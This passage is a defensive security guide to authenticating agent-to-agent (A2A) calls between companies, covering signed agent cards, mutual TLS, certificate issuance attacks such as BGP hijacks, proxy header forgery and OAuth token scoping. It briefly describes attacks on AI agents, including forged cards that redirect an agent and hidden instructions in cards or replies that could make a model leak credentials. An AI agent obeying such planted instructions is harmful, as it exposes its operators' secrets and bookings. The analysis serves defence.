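A certificate chain removes the need for the separate key file. The signature header's `x5c` field can hold the signer's certificate and the certificates above it, leading up to a trust anchor. Red Hat describes this arrangement in Kagenti, software that manages agents on Kubernetes. When an agent starts, it obtains a certificate from SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running programs, and signs its card with the matching private key. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain to a certificate it already trusts and reads the program's identity from the signing certificate.

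A verifier that takes the key from `x5c` without checking the chain has the same problem as with `jku`, since anyone can make a certificate. Checking the chain in A2A takes extra code, because the Python key function receives only `kid` and `jku`. Kagenti's arrangement is for agents on one platform. For it to work between companies, the buyer would have to accept the carrier's trust anchor and know which identity to expect.

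Sigstore, a project for signing software, has an agent card verifier that can require a particular code repository, build workflow or identity. These constraints are all optional, so a buyer has to set them to learn anything about the carrier from the result.

| Source of the key | What the buyer needs in advance | Forger with their own domain and key | Attacker who can edit the carrier's website |
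|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned key | the carrier's public key | fails | fails, if the private key is elsewhere |
| `jku` on the expected domain | the carrier's domain | fails | passes, if the site can serve a new key file |
| Certificate chain | a trust anchor and the expected identity | fails | fails, if the private key is elsewhere |

The location of the private key matters as much as the choice of method. AG2 can alter and re-sign a card for each request, so its server needs either the key or access to a service that signs on demand. An attacker who takes over that server can get any card signed. A carrier whose card rarely changes can sign it on another machine and upload the signed card.

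Pinning is the best choice for a handful of regular partners. A buyer with hundreds of partners may find it too much work to install every new key by hand, and in that case an exact `jku` address on a known domain is a reasonable compromise.

### Whether a signature proves the domain

Signing is often described as proof of where a card came from. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from a project that builds identity software for agents, says a signature lets the client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. The Linux Foundation's April announcement called signed cards a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". The specification says a client can verify that the card comes from the "claimed provider".

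A signature alone does not show that a card came from the provider it names. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the 14 top-level fields of a version 1.0 card, and none of them gives the domain where the card belongs. In the specification's sample card, the `jku` key address is on example.com, but the claimed provider is examplegeoservices.com. A client that checks the signature with that key learns only that somebody who can publish a key on example.com signed the card, not whether that person has any connection to the provider.

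The claim is true if the client has checked the key's address against a domain it already expected. But a buyer who found carrier-quotes.example through a search will still find a matching key there, because the impostor controls the whole domain.

A pinned key identifies who signed the card but not where it came from, since anyone can serve a copy. Copying the haulier's genuine card to evil.test does little damage, because its service URLs still lead to the haulier. An attacker could do more damage by swapping one genuine card for another. If the carrier signs the cards for its live and test agents with the same key, the attacker can replace the live card with the test card, and the buyer's bookings may go to a test system. The client can prevent this by also checking that the card lists the service URL it expected. Similarly, if a hosting platform signs all its customers' cards with one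 key, a valid signature identifies the platform but not the customer.

AGNTCY is more careful about its own Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the whole card. It says that verifying the badge establishes who issued it, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, also has verifiers check the issuer's authorisation and the credential's current status after they check the signature. Ghumare likewise says that signing an A2A card protects its integrity but doesn't settle whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. A correctly signed card can also contain false statements about what the agent does.

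### Changing and withdrawing keys

A card can have several signatures, so the carrier can change its key while buyers continue to verify the card. During the changeover, the carrier signs the card with both the old and the new key. AG2's client accepts a card if at least one signature verifies, so buyers who trust either key can continue. Buyers who pin keys need to receive the new one through a trusted route before the carrier stops signing with the old one, while those who use `jku` will find it in the carrier's file.

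This overlap is wrong for a stolen key. The thief can sign cards that pass verification for as long as clients accept the old key, so the carrier should withdraw the key at once, even though some calls will fail.

The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules include no way to check whether a key is either. The standard fields of a JSON Web Key, the usual format for the key file, don't include an expiry date. In practice, the carrier revokes a key by deleting it from the file, and clients notice when they next download it. A client that keeps the file for a week may accept the stolen key for that long. A buyer who has pinned the key won't notice the deletion, so the two firms should agree in advance on whom to call.

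### Old cards with valid signatures

An attacker can also reuse a card that the carrier itself signed. Suppose the carrier rented its agent from a platform in March, and its card listed carrier-haulage.agenthost.test. In June it moved the agent to its own host, published a new card and gave up the rented address. An attacker who rents that address can now submit the March card to a registry. The signature is still valid if the carrier hasn't changed its key. The domain check may not stop the attack either, because the buyer's engineer probably approved the link to agenthost.test in March and may not have removed it.

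The card has no issue or expiry date field, so a client can't tell from the signed contents whether the card is out of date. HTTP caching headers don't solve this, since they are outside the signature and whoever serves the old copy can set them. *Beyond DNS* (2025) noted the missing lifetime in an earlier version of the card. It proposed a signed record whose addresses expire after 5 to 15 minutes if they change often and after 1 to 6 hours if they don't, with revocation in under a second. *Cartograph* puts a timestamp in the signed part of its descriptions. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, would encode agent cards as SD-JWTs, a token format with standard fields for issue and expiry times.

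In version 1.0, the client can avoid the old copy by fetching the card again from carrier.example, as it does for the domain check. It can also remember the card's `version` and stop if the number goes down, but this is a weaker defence because `version` is free text and a new client has nothing to compare it with. The carrier can invalidate all its old cards by changing its key and deleting the old one, so it makes sense to do that whenever it gives up an address.

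### Cards with no signature

Under the specification, clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Summaries often soften this rule; *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) both describe it as advice to verify signatures when they are present. An attacker can easily defeat a client that follows the softer version by deleting the signature, because the client then skips the check. For this reason, AG2's client rejects every unsigned card once the developer has switched verification on. It applies the same check to cards from a registry or a disk, and to the extended card.

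Signing software has existed for about a year. In *feat*, a code change from December, the developer sokoliva (2025) added signing and verification to the official Python software development kit (SDK). An automated reviewer found that the first draft didn't let the client restrict which algorithms it would accept, which can allow an algorithm-confusion attack. The attacker changes `alg` to a method that uses one shared secret for both signing and checking, then signs the card using the text of the carrier's public key as the secret. A verifier that follows the changed `alg` checks the signature with the same public key and accepts the card. The SDK now takes a list of permitted algorithms. The list should be short, but one that is too short will reject some legitimate cards. For example, the agent software Bernstein signs its card with Ed25519, so a client limited to ES256 would refuse it.

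Ghumare reports that the JavaScript SDK also has functions for signing and verification. AG2 does neither by default, and its standard A2A installation doesn't include the optional package that the Python signing code needs.

Few publishers seem to sign their cards. AgentLair (2026) scored published cards and found in May that almost none had a signature and almost none of the publishers offered a key file. Exact figures are hard to find. Lane's July survey didn't count signatures, but it found that 12 of the 65 providers gave `skills` in a form other than a list, so standard software would probably fail to load those cards, let alone verify them.

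A signature is also worthless if the private key is public. The standards for web signatures print complete example keys, including the private half, so that programmers can test their code, and some programmers may leave those keys in place. Lumar's scanner compares card-signing keys with the examples in five of these standards. It rates a match as a medium-severity fault and doesn't treat an unsigned card as a fault, but it gives no count of the sites where it has found a match.

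A buyer who required a signature on every card would therefore reject nearly all the public ones. It is more practical to ask regular partners to sign their cards, record which partners have agreed, and refuse any unsigned card in the name of one that has. A signature adds little when the buyer has just found the seller in a catalogue, because the buyer doesn't know which key or domain to expect.

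## Mutual TLS between organisations

A signature shows who wrote a card, but it doesn't identify the caller to the carrier or protect the connection that carries the task. Mutual TLS does both, because each side proves its identity with a certificate.

### The handshake, message by message

The current version of the protocol is TLS 1.3. Its latest text is by Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a minor revision that kept the version number. When the buyer's agent connects to agents.carrier.example, the two sides exchange these messages:

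1. The agent sends `ClientHello`, with a random value, the ciphers it supports, its half of a key exchange and normally the host name it wants.
2. The server answers with `ServerHello`, which contains the other half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything that follows. Neither side knows yet who the other is.
3. The server sends `CertificateRequest`, which an ordinary web server leaves out. It states which signature algorithms the server accepts. It can also list acceptable CAs, which helps a buyer with several certificates to pick the right one.
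4. The server sends `Certificate`, containing its own certificate and any others needed to reach a trust anchor. Next comes `CertificateVerify`, a signature over a hash of the conversation so far, which proves that the server holds the private key. `Finished` is a checksum made with the new secret keys, and it exposes any tampering with the earlier messages.
5. The agent checks the chain, the dates, the name and the signature. If anything is wrong, it hangs up before it has shown its own certificate.
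6. The agent sends its own `Certificate`, `CertificateVerify` and `Finished`.
7. The server checks the agent's chain, dates, permitted uses and signature, then works out which partner the certificate belongs to.

The agent's signature in step 6 covers the whole conversation, including the server's certificate. An impostor who tricks the agent into connecting can't pass the signature on to the real carrier, because the carrier's conversation contains a different certificate and different random values. A bearer token has no such protection, so the impostor could copy it. A thief who steals the buyer's private key can use it to pose as the buyer, but not as the carrier.

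Step 7 is easy to misconfigure. If an agent has no suitable certificate, it sends an empty `Certificate` message, and the server may end the connection or continue with an unidentified caller. The same is true if the certificate comes from a CA the server doesn't know. Many web servers have an "optional" setting that lets the connection continue, and a carrier that uses it has to reject unidentified callers somewhere else.

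The buyer can't detect this mistake. Rescorla warns that a client cannot be sure whether the server accepted its certificate. The client also finishes its part of the handshake first, so its software may report a successful connection and discover the refusal only when it reads the reply. The carrier should test its own server by connecting once with no certificate and once with a certificate from an unknown CA, and both calls should fail.

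When the carrier posts an update to the buyer's webhook, the carrier's server is the TLS client, so it needs a client certificate if the buyer wants to know who is posting.

### Matching the server's name

*Service Identity in TLS* (RFC 9525; Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) sets the rules for the name check in step 5. The client first decides which name it expects, without using anything the server sends. It then looks for that name in the certificate's `subjectAltName` field and ignores the older Common Name field, which is free text. An asterisk can stand only for the whole leftmost label of a name.

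| Name in the certificate | Valid for agents.carrier.example? |
|---|---|
| `agents.carrier.example` | yes |
| `*.carrier.example` | yes |
| `carrier.example` | no |
| `*.agents.carrier.example` | no, it needs one more label |
| `a*.carrier.example` | no, the asterisk must be the whole label |
| `agents.carrier.example`, in the Common Name only | no |

Wildcard certificates are convenient but risky. If the carrier installs one certificate for `*.carrier.example` on all its machines, an attacker who breaks into the staff newsletter server gets a key that also works for the freight agent's name.

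When no name matches, an automated client should end the connection and log the error. Developers may provide a setting that turns the check off, but the check must be on by default. Saint-Andre and Salz point out that the result is only as reliable as the starting address. A client agent should therefore run the domain check on the service URL first.

### How an attacker gets a genuine certificate

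All of this assumes that CAs give certificates for carrier.example only to the carrier. A CA typically tests control of a name by asking the applicant to publish a random value on the website or in DNS, then looking for it there. Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* explains that the web check often runs over unencrypted HTTP because the server may not have a certificate yet. An attacker who can divert the CA's lookup can therefore answer it and receive a genuine certificate.

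An attacker can do this through the routing system as well as by taking over the carrier's DNS records. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a network can announce a block that belongs to somebody else. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block, so a false route for a small part of a large block can draw traffic from most of the internet.

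*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* describes how researchers used this kind of attack to obtain false certificates from all of the five largest CAs of the time. They also studied the domains behind 1.8 million certificates and found 72% of them vulnerable.

Criminals have used it too. On 28 August 2026, a Romanian hosting network began announcing a block of 256 addresses belonging to Hetzner, a German hosting company. According to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*, the block held the update server for Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual machines. The false route lasted about 33 hours, with one interruption. During that time the attacker got a real certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free CA, for 26 domains belonging to Virtualizor's maker, Softaculous. The attacker then served an update containing a back door to machines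 that requested an update. Much like a client agent, those machines connected on their own and acted on what came back.

Kentik, a network-monitoring company, considers a valid certificate essential to this kind of hijack and compares the attack with a 2022 theft from KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. The KLAYswap attackers diverted traffic for developers.kakao.com, got a certificate for that name from the certificate authority ZeroSSL, and sent the exchange's users a malicious script.

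The main countermeasure is for the CA to repeat its lookup from several places, so that a false route has to reach all or most of them. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, made this a requirement. SwissSign, a Swiss CA, says the rule requires two remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart starting in September 2025, rising in steps to four in June 2026 and five that December.

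The rules already required four locations when Let's Encrypt issued the Softaculous certificate. The false route presumably reached nearly all of them. It also passed route origin validation, which many networks apply to BGP announcements. This validation checks only the network named at the far end of a route, so a hijacker can pass by claiming to offer a path to the rightful owner.

Certificate transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists of certificates, help with detection. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to log a preliminary copy of each certificate before they issue it. The carrier and its partners can watch the logs for the carrier's names. In a 33-hour attack, they would have time to notice a strange certificate and warn people, if somebody reads the alert at the weekend. Chrome can also protect its users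 directly by refusing a certificate that isn't logged, but most of the HTTPS libraries that agents use don't check whether a certificate has been logged.

The carrier can also publish a CAA record, a DNS entry naming the CAs that may issue certificates for its domain. RFC 8657, an extension to CAA, can narrow this permission to one customer account at one CA. An attacker with a different account then cannot get a certificate for the domain unless they can also falsify the CA's DNS lookups. In May 2026 the CA/Browser Forum held a ballot on whether to have CAs process these extra restrictions.

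For stronger protection with regular partners, the buyer can configure its agent to accept only certificates from the carrier's private CA for agents.carrier.example. The agent will then reject a certificate for that host from any public CA. The carrier would need a separate host for callers that don't have its private root.

### Matching the client's certificate to a partner

In step 7, the carrier has no URL to compare with the buyer's certificate, because the buyer made the call. A valid chain shows only that a CA the carrier accepts issued the certificate. If that CA sells certificates to the public, any of its customers can pass this check.

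The carrier therefore needs its own record of which certificate names belong to which partners. No general standard defines a format for those names, and Saint-Andre and Salz leave client identities out of scope, so the two firms have to agree on one. A DNS name such as `agents.buyer.example` is a sensible choice, and it belongs in `subjectAltName` for the same reasons a server's name does.

certified's *Integrate with A2A*, the documentation of a Python library, shows how this might look in practice. Each server keeps a directory called `known_clients` that contains the certificates it trusts. The TLS layer drops callers who fail the check before any A2A message arrives. The sample code then reads the Common Name from the caller's certificate and passes it to the agent as the user's name.

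This works well with one CA, as in the documentation's example. It becomes unsafe if the carrier puts CAs from two partners in the directory, because either partner could issue a certificate with the other's Common Name. A buyer that files signing keys without recording their owners makes the same mistake. The carrier can avoid it by looking up the name and the CA together:

```python
PARTNERS = {
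    # (fingerprint of the trust anchor, DNS name): partner
    ("9f3c...", "agents.buyer.example"):   "buyer",
    ("41d7...", "agents.shipper.example"): "shipper",
}

def identify(verified_chain):
    anchor = fingerprint(verified_chain[-1])
    names = dns_names(verified_chain[0])     # from subjectAltName
    found = {PARTNERS.get((anchor, name)) for name in names} - {None}
    if len(found) != 1:
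        raise PermissionError("certificate matches no single partner")
    return found.pop()
```

The function needs the chain that the TLS library verified rather than the list that the client sent, which may contain extra certificates or leave out the trust anchor.

An agent card can declare that callers need a client certificate, but the sample card in the certified library names the issuing CA only in a free-text description. A stranger's agent couldn't reliably act on that description, and wouldn't have a certificate from that CA anyway. In the library's client example, an engineer first registers the server, and the agent then fetches the card over the mutual TLS connection. The client checks the server before it reads the card, so a forged copy elsewhere does no harm.

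### Public CAs stop issuing client certificates

A certificate can list its permitted uses in a field called extended key usage. Until recently, many public certificates allowed both server and client authentication, so the buyer could use its website's certificate to identify its agent to the carrier. This is ending because Google wants the CAs that Chrome trusts to issue certificates only for websites.

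Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, thinks the separation is reasonable because software has often failed to check the permitted uses, and a fault in one use can spread to another. His example is the Flame malware of 2012, whose makers exploited a Microsoft certificate system that served two purposes. They used its remote-desktop service to gain the ability to sign false Windows updates. Ristić suspects that Chrome's developers mainly wanted to change the rules for websites without waiting for everyone else.

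Accounts of the deadline conflict because Chrome moved it. The earlier version of the policy, which Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client Certificates* quotes, set 15 June 2026 as the date from which new certificates could allow only server authentication. Root Causes, a podcast about certificates, places the change around the end of January 2026, and the current policy is dated 5 February. It has two dates:

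- Intermediate CAs that a CA company registers on or after 15 June 2026 may allow only server authentication.
- Certificates for customers may allow only server authentication if the CA issues them on or after 15 March 2027.

The second date is the deadline that matters to a company with a client certificate, but most CAs moved earlier. Let's Encrypt kept a temporary option for existing users until July. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) set out a two-phase withdrawal, and ZeroSSL stopped in a single step. DigiCert still offers client authentication to customers who ask for it, according to its *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*.

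| CA | Left out by default from | Unavailable from |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSSL | 14 October 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Google Trust Services | week of 10 November 2025 | week of 13 April 2026 |
| Let's Encrypt | 11 February 2026 (planned date) | after 8 July 2026 |
| DigiCert | 1 October 2025 | 1 March 2027 |

DigiCert's existing certificates will remain valid until they expire. Public certificates can now last at most 200 days, according to Encryption Consulting, so the last of DigiCert's existing ones will expire by mid-September 2027.

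The requirement to remove client authentication from TLS server certificates comes from Chrome's policy. *Removal of the Client Authentication EKU from TLS Server Certificates*, a page from the CA SSL.com, attributes it to the CA/Browser Forum, but the hosts of Root Causes say it isn't one of the Forum's rules. At a Forum meeting in March, a Mozilla representative who was asked about dropping client authentication said nothing was planned immediately, according to the minutes (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Chrome's policy doesn't forbid client certificates themselves, so CAs can still issue them from roots outside Chrome's list, and companies can issue them from private CAs.

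Some mail and chat software has responded by accepting server-only certificates from clients. A carrier could do the same, but it would be relying on a certificate whose issuer never meant it to identify a caller. Anyone who hijacked the buyer's domain could also get such a certificate and call the carrier as the buyer. The old dual-use certificates had the same weakness, so their withdrawal may do some good for calls between companies, though it creates more work.

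### Choosing a replacement

The most direct replacement is for each company to run a private CA and give its root certificate to its partners. The buyer's CA issues a certificate to its purchasing agent, and the carrier installs the buyer's root as a trust anchor. The two companies can exchange roots when they set up the account. Google Trust Services recommends private CAs for client authentication, and cloud providers sell them as a service.

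The number of exchanges grows quickly if every company deals with every other. Each of n companies then has n − 1 partners, and each exchange involves two companies, so there are n(n − 1)/2 exchanges. Ten companies need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. Each exchange means installing two roots, one at each end, and a company that replaces its root has to contact every partner again. These figures are upper limits, because a company needs exchanges only with its own partners. A buyer with twelve hauliers needs twelve, however many other companies use A2A.

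With a shared CA, each company enrols once and installs the same root, so members can recognise each other's certificates. DigiCert runs a shared CA under rules from ASC X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry. It began as a service for financial institutions, but Ristić notes that DigiCert has since added other uses. DigiCert (2025) reports that Chrome's developers mentioned X9 as a good alternative for mutual TLS. DigiCert sells the service, so this isn't a neutral recommendation, but the service does fit the need.

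A shared CA makes the partner lookup more important, because every member, including the carrier's competitors, holds a certificate that passes the chain check. A mistake at the CA also affects every member. Ristić adds that the requirement to log certificates publicly applies to the web's CAs and may not extend to their replacements. If a shared CA doesn't log its certificates, the buyer can't check a public record for certificates that somebody else obtained in its name.

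SPIFFE federation automates part of the exchange of private roots. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs, and SPIRE, which Kagenti uses to sign cards, is software that implements it. Each certificate contains a name such as `spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing`, where `buyer.example` is the trust domain. Each trust domain has its own root certificates. To federate, the buyer publishes its roots at a web address, and the carrier's software downloads them regularly. The carrier publishes its own roots for the buyer in the same way.

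An engineer still has to enter each partner's trust domain and web address, so the number of relationships stays the same. After that, new roots download automatically. The standard also ties each set of roots to one trust domain, which prevents one partner's CA from issuing names that belong to another. The download is the weak point, because if it relies on an ordinary web certificate, an attacker who hijacks buyer.example at the right moment can supply false roots. The two firms can avoid this by protecting the download with SPIFFE certificates, but they then need to exchange the first set of roots by hand.

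The last option is to pin individual certificates. The carrier stores the buyer's exact client certificate and accepts no other certificate under that name. Neither firm needs a CA, since the certificate can be self-signed, but the buyer has to send a new certificate at every renewal. If the carrier pins only the public key, renewals that keep the same key need no action.

| Arrangement | Set-up among n companies | When a client certificate is renewed | When a root changes |
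|---|---|---|---|
| Private roots | up to n(n − 1)/2 exchanges | nothing to do | every partner installs the new root |
| Shared CA | n enrolments | nothing to do | every member installs the new root |
| SPIFFE federation | up to n(n − 1)/2 links | nothing to do | partners download the new root |
| Pinned certificates | up to n(n − 1)/2 exchanges | every partner installs the new certificate | no root |

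*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, lists similar choices for agents in different organisations. The organisations can share a root CA, one can explicitly trust the other's CA, or both can use a public CA. The proposal dates from August 2026, when public CAs were already phasing out client certificates.

Pinning is enough for a carrier with two or three partners. Private roots suit a carrier with a few dozen partners, and SPIFFE is worth adding if both firms already run it. A shared CA makes sense mainly in an industry that already has one, because somebody has to write its rules and check its members.

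### Expiry and revocation

An expired client certificate stops every call at once, and if nobody is monitoring the agents, a missed delivery may be the first sign of the problem. In practice, renewal therefore has to be automatic. Private CAs can choose their own certificate lifetimes, but public server certificates are getting shorter lifetimes. Encryption Consulting gives the maximum as 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt has offered 45-day certificates to early adopters since May. With a 45- or 47-day certificate, a buyer that pins the carrier's public server certificate would have to replace the pin about eight times a year.

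If a thief gets the buyer's private key, the buyer needs the carrier to stop accepting the certificate before it expires. The buyer's CA can publish a revocation list for the carrier's server to download, or the server can query the CA about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). TLS also lets the server request a recent OCSP response from the client, but the client may omit it. Support for OCSP is shrinking on the public web. According to its *Upcoming Features* page, Let's Encrypt removed the OCSP address from its certificates in May 2025.

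If the carrier's server can't download the certificate revocation list, Trujillo's proposal requires it to refuse the call. This is safe, but a fault at the buyer's CA then cuts off the buyer's agents. A reasonable compromise is to keep using the last downloaded list until it expires, then refuse calls.

Very short certificate lifetimes avoid most of this. In Trujillo's example, an agent's certificate lasts one hour, and the certificate of any agent it starts lasts 15 minutes. A stolen key is then useful only until the certificate expires, unless the thief can also request new certificates.

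Session resumption may also delay the effect of revocation. After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket that lets it reconnect without the certificate exchange. Under TLS 1.3, a ticket can last up to a week, and a server that accepts one can't request a client certificate in the same handshake. If the carrier's software checks for revocation only in full handshakes, a thief who connected on Monday could still reconnect on Friday, after the certificate has been revoked. A connection that was already open could also continue after the revocation.

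The quickest remedy is for the carrier to delete the partner's entry from its own partner table. If the software looks up the partner at each request, this blocks the thief immediately, regardless of what the CA has published.

### When a load balancer ends the TLS connection

Callers seldom connect directly to the program that handles their requests in a large service. A load balancer or other proxy receives the TLS connection, decrypts the request and forwards it over a second connection. The client certificate reaches only the proxy, because the program took no part in the first connection's handshake.

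This can break software that worked in testing. The sample code from certified reads the certificate from the connection that reaches the A2A program. Behind a proxy, the code would find no certificate and treat every caller as unauthenticated. If the proxy has its own client certificate, the code would read that one instead and report the same name for every partner.

The usual solution is for the proxy to copy the certificate into an HTTP header. RFC 9440, which the IETF published in 2023, defines a standard header for this:

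```text
Client-Cert: :MIIC...base64 text of the certificate...:
```

The program behind the proxy reads the header and looks up the partner. It doesn't see the agent's `CertificateVerify` signature, so it has to take the proxy's word that the caller held the private key. A certificate isn't secret, and an attacker who has a copy of the buyer's could try to send this header themselves. There are two ways in:

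- The attacker connects to the proxy without a client certificate and includes a forged `Client-Cert` header. If the proxy forwards it unchanged, the program sees a request from the buyer.
- The attacker goes around the proxy, perhaps from another machine in the carrier's network or through a forgotten public address, and sends the forged header directly to the program.

To stop the first attack, the proxy must delete any such header from every incoming request, even when the caller has no certificate, before it adds its own. It must also delete variants of the name, since some application servers treat `Client_Cert` and `Client-Cert` as the same header. Older proxies use other names, and a program that still reads one of those may accept a forged header that the proxy isn't configured to remove.

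To stop the second attack, the program should accept connections only from the proxy. A second mutual TLS connection between the two works well because the program can check the proxy's certificate before it uses the header. The carrier can test both defences by sending a forged header through the proxy and then directly to the program.

The buyer may also have a proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it. This breaks mutual TLS unless the proxy holds the client's private key or a client certificate of its own. If the buyer gives the proxy one certificate for all outgoing calls, the carrier can no longer tell the buyer's agents apart.

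### What the certificate names

Even when mutual TLS is set up perfectly, the certificate usually names a machine or an organisation. Suppose the buyer runs its purchasing agent and an invoice agent on one server with one certificate for `agents.buyer.example`. The carrier can tell that a call came from the buyer, but not which agent made it. If an attacker plants instructions that the invoice agent follows, the agent's calls to the carrier still arrive with a valid certificate, and the attacker doesn't need the private key.

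The buyer can narrow this down by giving each agent its own certificate and key, as SPIFFE names allow. The carrier then has to trust the buyer's CA to assign those names properly, since it can't see inside the buyer's systems. Separate certificates are still worth using because the carrier can let the purchasing agent book shipments and limit the invoice agent to reading bills, and either firm can cut off one agent without stopping the other.

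Mutual TLS can't easily identify the user or the task, because the handshake is over before the agent sends its first request, and one connection may carry requests for many employees. For example, a certificate for `purchasing.buyer.example` can't show that a particular manager approved a booking for twelve pallets on Friday.

Trujillo's proposal goes further than most by putting an agent's permitted operations into its certificate, along with limits on which other agents it may start. Yet it also states that a certificate that passes all its basic checks establishes only identity, not authorisation. The documentation of certified makes the same distinction. Its second sample card requires both a client certificate and a token in each request, so a caller with only the certificate can connect but can't do anything. The carrier can also make such a token sender-constrained by tying it to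 the client certificate.

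## Application-level authentication and tying tokens to the connection

A client certificate usually doesn't show which agent is calling, for whom or with what permission, so the agent has to prove these things at the application layer with a credential in each request. If the carrier doesn't use mutual TLS, this credential is the only evidence of who is calling.

### The five schemes in an agent card

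A2A has no login method of its own. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a remote agent uses existing web methods, and its card lists which of five schemes it accepts:

| Scheme | What the caller presents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | a fixed string in a header, a cookie or the URL | works for anyone who copies it, often for months |
| HTTP authentication | a password or token in the `Authorization` header | the same, if the password or token lasts a long time |
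| OAuth 2.0 | a token from an authorization server | the client has to find the right server |
| OpenID Connect | a token from an identity provider | the client has to find the right provider |
| Mutual TLS | a client certificate | usually identifies a company or machine, not a user |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity and are hard to replace. The document is a set of recommendations by engineers at Okta, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and other companies. An API key is probably good enough for a public price list, but OAuth is better for bookings because its tokens can expire within minutes and carry limited permissions.

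### One OAuth call, step by step

The carrier's card lists OAuth's client-credentials flow, in which a program logs in as itself and no person has to approve. The purchasing agent first contacts the carrier's authorization server, the server that issues tokens. The body of the request is really a single line:

```text
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.carrier.example
Authorization: Basic (identifier and secret, in base64)
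Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&scope=quote
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fagents.carrier.example%2Fa2a
```

The `scope` is the permission the agent wants. The `resource` parameter, an optional extension to OAuth, gives the address where the agent will use the token. If the secret is right and the buyer's account allows quotes, the server returns an access token. This is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of JSON that the server has signed:

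```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.carrier.example",
  "aud": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a",
  "sub": "buyer-purchasing",
  "client_id": "buyer-purchasing",
  "scope": "quote",
  "iat": 1796374800,
  "exp": 1796375400
}
```

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970. The server issued this token at 09:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, and it expires ten minutes later. The purchasing agent puts the token in the `Authorization` header of its A2A request, and the freight agent checks it:

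| Part of the token | What the freight agent checks | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | it verifies with the login server's public key | 401 |
| Issuer (`iss`) | it is exactly the login server in the carrier's settings | 401 |
| Audience (`aud`) | it is the freight agent's own service URL | 401 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | the time has not passed | 401 |
| Scope (`scope`) | it covers the work in the request | 403 |

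The issuer and its keys have to come from the carrier's own settings. If the software fetched a key from whatever issuer the token listed, anyone could issue tokens it would accept, much as anyone can sign a card and point `jku` to their own key. If a token is a random string with nothing to read, the freight agent has to ask the authorization server for the same details.

Status 401 means authentication failed, so the client may need a new token. Status 403 means the server has authenticated the caller but the caller lacks permission, so another token with the same scope won't help. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires remote agents to make this distinction and advises them to state which permission is missing.

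A 403 is unsuitable when the buyer asks for a task that belongs to another customer, because it would confirm that the task exists. The specification forbids revealing this, although it also lists this case among its examples of a 403. Ghumare recommends giving the same answer whether the task is missing or belongs to somebody else, and "not found" is the safe one to give.

Checking the scope is harder in A2A than in an ordinary web interface, where booking and quoting would have separate addresses. AGNTCY points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, so the freight agent has to infer it from the text. If its language model classifies "hold a lorry for Friday" as a quote or a booking, it in effect determines which permission the buyer needs. The carrier should therefore check for the booking permission again in the code that makes the booking, however the model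 classified the request. AGNTCY also sketches an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance, though nobody has registered one. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do, since callers could otherwise grant themselves permissions.

The buyer's language model should never receive the secret or the token. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement, because instructions hidden in a card or a reply could otherwise cause the model to reveal them. The surrounding program can add the header after the model has written the message.

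### Replay and forwarding

A thief who finds the buyer's bearer token in a log file can call the carrier as the buyer until the token expires. Short lifetimes help, but a program can make hundreds of bookings in ten minutes.

Misuse could also come from the remote agent, because the client sends it a working token with every call. Suppose the freight agent needs storage in Lyon and contacts an agent at depot.example, another fictional firm. If the freight agent includes the buyer's token in its request, the depot can call the carrier as the buyer. The damage could be worse if the carrier and the depot both accepted tokens from the same login service, because the carrier could then use the buyer's token at the depot. Kasselman and colleagues advise that tools not forward the tokens they receive to other services.

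An impostor can collect tokens in the same way. According to the IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, this attack depends on the client learning the server's address at runtime. A2A clients learn addresses at runtime when they find agents through cards.

Webhooks reverse the roles, so the buyer gives the carrier a credential, typically a bearer token, and the carrier presents it when it posts an update. Ghumare recommends a different token for each webhook. Anyone who steals one can then send false updates only to that webhook. The buyer must also check that the update is for a task it expects.

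### Restricting the audience

The audience field (`aud`) in the sample token limits where the token works. A depot that checks `aud` will reject a token issued for the carrier, even if both firms use the same login service.

The IETF's guidance says to use the actual URL that the client will call as a token's audience, because an impostor can reuse a token with a more general one. Suppose the carrier's tokens have a general audience such as `freight-api`, and a false card directs a purchasing agent to evil.test. The agent asks for a `freight-api` token and sends it there. The impostor passes it to the real carrier, which accepts it because the audience is correct. If the audience were the URL, the agent would ask for a token for evil.test, which the real carrier would refuse. Better still, an authorization server that knows all the carrier's service URLs can refuse to issue such a token.

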